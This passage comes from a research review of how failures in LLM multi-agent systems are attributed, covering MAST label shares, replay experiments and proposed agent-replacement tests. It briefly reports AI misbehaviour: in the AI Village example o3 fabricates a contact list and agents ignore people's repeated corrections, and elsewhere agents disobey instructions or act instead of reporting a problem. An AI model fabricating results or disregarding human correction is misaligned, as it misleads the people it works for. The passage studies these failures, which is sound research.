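If the structural view is right, prompt changes will often leave the behaviour in place, while a redesign with the same model and compute will remove it and raise success. Researchers would need to specify the redesign in advance, since otherwise they could dismiss any failed fix as too superficial. The AG2 results slightly favour the symptom view, because the arrangement that removed more failure labels didn't solve more problems. But an LLM judge assigned those labels, and it may have been more or less accurate on the new conversations.

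Researchers can test whether the content of a diagnosis matters by restarting failed runs from the same point and varying only what they tell the agent. *Fine-MFA* (2026) uses this design for agents that operate graphical interfaces or carry out embodied tasks, with the same model, settings and starting state in every condition. A test of multi-agent systems should include a condition in which the agents receive a plausible but wrong diagnosis. If the wrong diagnosis helped as much as the right one, the benefit would come from the interruption.

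Step repetition would be an easy place to start. A framework can block identical tool calls while still allowing a retry after a timeout, so there would be little doubt that the repetition had stopped. Repetition was so common in the successful IT operations runs that blocking it might well not change the outcomes there.

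## How many failures have no single faulty agent

None of the studies discussed so far measured how many failures have no single faulty agent. The MAST percentages alone could support answers from zero to 76%, partly because "no single faulty agent" can mean three different things.

A multi-agent system can fail even when every agent acts reasonably. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical retailer with three agents. A forecasting agent predicts that demand for retro games consoles will rise by 300%. The inventory agent orders enough stock to meet that demand at current prices, while the pricing agent raises prices by 250% to profit from the same forecast. Either decision might have made sense alone, but together they leave the retailer with a warehouse full of consoles that hardly anyone buys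 at the new prices.

In other runs, several agents make mistakes, but no single mistake is decisive. In the museum question, for example, one agent got the closing time wrong and another got the ticket price wrong.

The fault can also lie in the design or the instructions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company chatbot that passes a contractor's travel request to a booking agent as plain text, without the departure airport or class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually right, and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had to use a form with a field for each detail, the booking agent would see the empty fields and ask for the missing information.

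These meanings overlap. One could call the retailer's loss a design fault, since nothing made the inventory and pricing agents coordinate. One could also blame the agents in both examples. The booking agent could have asked anyway, and Reid and colleagues list the retailer example under "deficient theory of mind", agents' failure to allow for what others know or will do. Someone who expects more of each agent will count fewer failures as having no faulty agent.

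### Recounting the MAST labels

People tend to quote MAST's figure of 32.3% for inter-agent misalignment. Reid and colleagues write in their 2026 report that "roughly one in 3 failures" in an empirical study was miscoordination between agents, and the failure types they list are MAST's.

But 13.2 of the 32.3 percentage points that Cemri and colleagues report are for reasoning-action mismatch, which an agent working alone can also show. Conversation resets and task derailment can involve just one agent. Only three modes need a second party: failing to ask for clarification (6.8%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%) and withholding information (0.85%).

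| What counts | Share of all labels |
|---|---|
| The three modes that need a second party | 9.6% |
| All inter-agent misalignment except reasoning-action mismatch | 19.1% |
| All inter-agent misalignment | 32.3% |
| All system design issues | 44.2% |
| All inter-agent misalignment and system design issues | 76.5% |

No row matches any of the three meanings well. MAST has no mode for a run in which every agent acted reasonably, because every mode describes something agents did wrong. The modes that need a second party don't reliably identify runs where several agents erred, because the fault can still be one agent's. The agent that agreed a painter needed 49 more hours and then answered 14 ignored another agent's correction, but the mistake was its own. The 44.2% for system design is not a reasonable estimate of design faults, because the labels don't identify causes and the figure includes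 agents that disobeyed clear instructions.

These figures are also shares of labels, which can be very different from shares of runs. In the 100 runs of ChatDev with CodeLlama, the three second-party modes accounted for 60 of the 801 labels, or 7.5%. One of these modes, ignored input, appeared in 42 runs, so at least 42% of the runs had a second-party mode.

At most three of those 100 runs can have had only these modes, because step repetition appeared in the other 97. Across all four combinations of framework and open model, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of 23 runs in 400, or just under 6%. Sixteen of those 23 would have to come from MetaGPT with Qwen, and the true total could be zero. The counts don't separate failed runs from successful ones, and they come from old models. Still, they suggest that a communication failure rarely appears in a log without another failure mode.

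These percentages also depend on which errors the taxonomy leaves out. *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting faults in multi-agent systems, adds two categories to MAST, one for single-agent weaknesses, such as faulty arithmetic or following a distractor, and one for errors that spread from an earlier failure. If annotators had added 50 labels for single-agent errors to every 100 MAST labels, the 9.6% would have fallen to 6.4% without any change in how the agents worked together.

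*Ask Your Advisor* gives each failed run one primary label, so its results are shares of those runs. However, the study excludes failed runs without a usable trace, and some inter-agent failure modes can appear only if the agents communicate. A single label also can't show that two errors both had to be corrected for the run to succeed.

### What the other studies can contribute

In most blame datasets, annotators have to name one agent for every failure, so the share of failures with no single faulty agent is zero by construction. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* keeps the experts' different answers, but two experts marking different steps doesn't mean both steps needed correcting.

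The closest thing to a direct count comes from Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*. They reread 29 failures on GAIA questions from the Who&When dataset and considered the official label uncertain in 14. Some of the 14 had more than one source of uncertainty:

- In nine, the system had tried several plans, each of which could have its own decisive error.
- In seven, the researchers found no clear error at the step that the label named.
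- In five, they couldn't assign the blame clearly because the problem lay in how the agents worked together.

Five out of 29 is 17%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 35%. In one of these runs, the orchestrator told the web-browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist. The browsing agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. Ma and colleagues reasonably conclude that blaming either agent alone would be wrong. But either a correct instruction or a report that the control was missing might have saved the run. The 17% therefore measures how often blame was shared or unclear, and some of those runs may still have had a single decisive error.

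Controlled experiments such as *CooperBench* measure how much success a team loses, not which of its failures lack a single culprit.

In the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, the average failed run had errors under more than three of the six headings, since the shares of failed runs with errors under each heading add up to about 333%. Some of these headings, such as premature consensus, describe the whole group. But a run can contain mistakes by three agents and still fail because of only one. Huang and colleagues found errors that seemed not to decide the outcome in 75% of failed runs and 54% of successful ones.

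### Predictions from theory

In their 2026 report for Gradient Institute, which the Australian government supported, Reid and colleagues use the term *diffuse causation* for failures in which no step was decisive, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. They distinguish this from cases where the log is incomplete or the decisive step is hard to identify, which better records could solve. With diffuse causation, they argue, the outcome can only be attributed to all the participating agents together.

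They give no estimate of how often this happens. They also describe *shared-understanding drift*, in which agents adapt to one another's terms and assumptions until these no longer match the facts, even though no agent made an initial error. Their real example comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. Four agents then spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

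This failure started with one agent's error, as Reid and colleagues acknowledge. It is good evidence that a group can entrench such an error, but it doesn't show that drift can begin without one.

The 2025 report lists six kinds of failure in multi-agent systems that a single organisation controls. They differ in whether one agent is at fault:

- In a *cascading reliability failure*, one agent's error spreads. In the report's example, a forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units as 105,000, and the agents for purchasing, production and transport all plan for the larger number.
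- In a *monoculture collapse*, agents built on the same model share a blind spot and make the same mistake together.
- With *conformity bias*, agents reinforce one another's errors until the group agrees on a wrong answer.
- *Communication failures*, *deficient theory of mind* and *mixed motives* (where agents pursue goals that conflict) can all occur when each agent's decision looks reasonable from its own position.

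Reid and colleagues derive this list largely from known weaknesses of language models and illustrate it with invented cases. They suggest ways to test for each failure but don't report how often each occurs. The list is useful for deciding what to look for, and later studies can check parts of it. Reid and colleagues link conformity bias, for example, to sycophancy, the tendency of models to be too agreeable. Pitre and colleagues found that premature consensus was common in failed debates, but sycophancy was one of their rarest labels, so their results give little support to the idea that sycophancy led the groups to settle on wrong answers.

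These failures may also be less common in business use than in research on teams of agents. For the 2026 report, Reid and colleagues consulted companies including insurers, online marketplaces and start-ups. In mid-2026, few organisations deliberately connected their agents, apart from coding tools that start several workers at once. Customer-facing systems often had only one active agent at a time, and each agent received the whole original request, so agents had little opportunity to misunderstand each other.

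### Replacing one agent at a time

A direct measurement would start with a representative sample of failed runs. Researchers would restart each run, replace everything that one agent did with correct steps, and let the other agents respond as usual. They would repeat this for every agent, and then for every pair of agents. The share of failures with no single faulty agent would be

failed runs that no single replacement saves / all failed runs

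Suppose a system has a planner, a searcher and a checker, and the researchers test ten failed runs.

| Failed runs | What makes the run succeed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Replacing the searcher | One agent was at fault |
| 2 | Replacing either the searcher or the checker | Both agents erred, and either could have saved the run |
| 2 | Replacing the planner and the searcher together | Both agents erred, and neither error was decisive alone |
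| 1 | No single agent or pair | The design or the instructions were at fault |

Three of the ten runs fail no matter which single agent is replaced, so 30% of the failures have no single faulty agent. In two other runs, replacing either of two agents would prevent the failure. That leaves five runs, or 50%, in which exactly one agent could have prevented it. To confirm the explanation for the last run, the researchers would have to change the design while keeping the original agents and see whether the run succeeds.

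*Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* includes a small test of this kind that replaces messages instead of whole agents. In each of 24 arithmetic tasks, a planner passed work to two solvers, and a fourth agent combined their results. The researchers corrupted the number that one or both solvers sent, then restored the correct messages one at a time and in pairs. In eight tasks, the run succeeded only when they restored both messages, so testing single messages missed the repair. The researchers planted equal numbers of each type of fault, so this proportion doesn't show how common such failures are in practice.

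### Difficulties with the test

The biggest difficulty is deciding what counts as a correct step. If any step that leads to success counts, the agent that writes the final answer could always have prevented the failure by writing the correct answer. The share of failures with no single faulty agent would then be zero, whatever had happened earlier.

A better standard is what a competent agent would have done with the same role, instructions and information, but applying it requires judgement. In another invented example from the 2025 report, an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable". The agent means that the substation is no longer about to fail, though it can't yet carry a full load. The agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean repaired and tells residents to use power as normal. The surge in demand causes a second blackout. One more sentence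 from the grid agent would have prevented this, but annotators could easily disagree about whether leaving it out was a mistake.

Someone also has to write the replacement steps. Huang and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to correct single errors in 700 runs, half of which had failed. They covered seven combinations of system and benchmark, and compared each correction with a replay that kept the original step. In four combinations, the corrections saved 23 to 46 percentage points more of the failed runs than the unchanged replays. The judge had considered these errors non-decisive, so reading a log seems to be a poor way to tell which errors matter. However, three of the four largest gains were on multiple-choice exam questions, where a correction from a strong model could easily give away part of the answer.

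Chance is another problem. When Huang and colleagues replayed failed AG2 runs on school mathematics without changing anything, 42% succeeded. If every failed run had that chance, trying three useless replacements once each would appear to save

1 − 0.58³ ≈ 80%

of the runs, and the test would find far too few failures without a single culprit. The opposite error is also possible. Successful Magentic-One runs succeeded again in only 37% of unchanged replays, so a good replacement can fail through bad luck.

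*ReplayRCA* (2026), which studies agents that work alone, deals with this by continuing the run five times with the replacement step and five times with the original one. Its score is the difference between the two success rates. Five attempts with each step are too few to classify a single run with much confidence. If the true success rates were 10% and 50%, the standard error of the difference would be about 26 percentage points.

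Replays also need the same environment as the original run. In one web task that Luan and colleagues replayed, Wikipedia answered the original request but rejected the repeated one because of a request limit.

The number of replays needed depends on how much the researchers replace at a time. The failed runs in *LongRCA Bench* average 156 steps, which form 12,090 pairs. For a run of that length, testing every step and every pair five times, along with five unchanged replays, would take over 61,000 replays. If the run had four agents, testing every agent and every pair of agents the same way would take only 55. But a substitute agent then has to act correctly for the rest of the run, and an unusually capable one might make up for its partners' mistakes.

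Replacing a pair of agents doesn't always fix the failure either. If five agents decide by majority vote and a shared blind spot makes all of them wrong, correcting the decision requires replacing at least three. Someone who tested only single agents and pairs would wrongly conclude that no set of agents was to blame.

An unsuccessful repair is weak evidence that no single agent was at fault. In *DoVer*, Ma and colleagues repaired 18% and 28% of failed Magentic-One runs on two benchmarks, and 49% of failed AG2 runs on mathematics problems. They sometimes found several changes that each repaired the same run. But they changed only plans and the orchestrator's instructions. They couldn't, for example, give the browsing agent a tool for searching within a page. If a run failed because that tool was missing, the design was at fault, but the failed repair would look the same as one that failed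 because the new instruction was bad.
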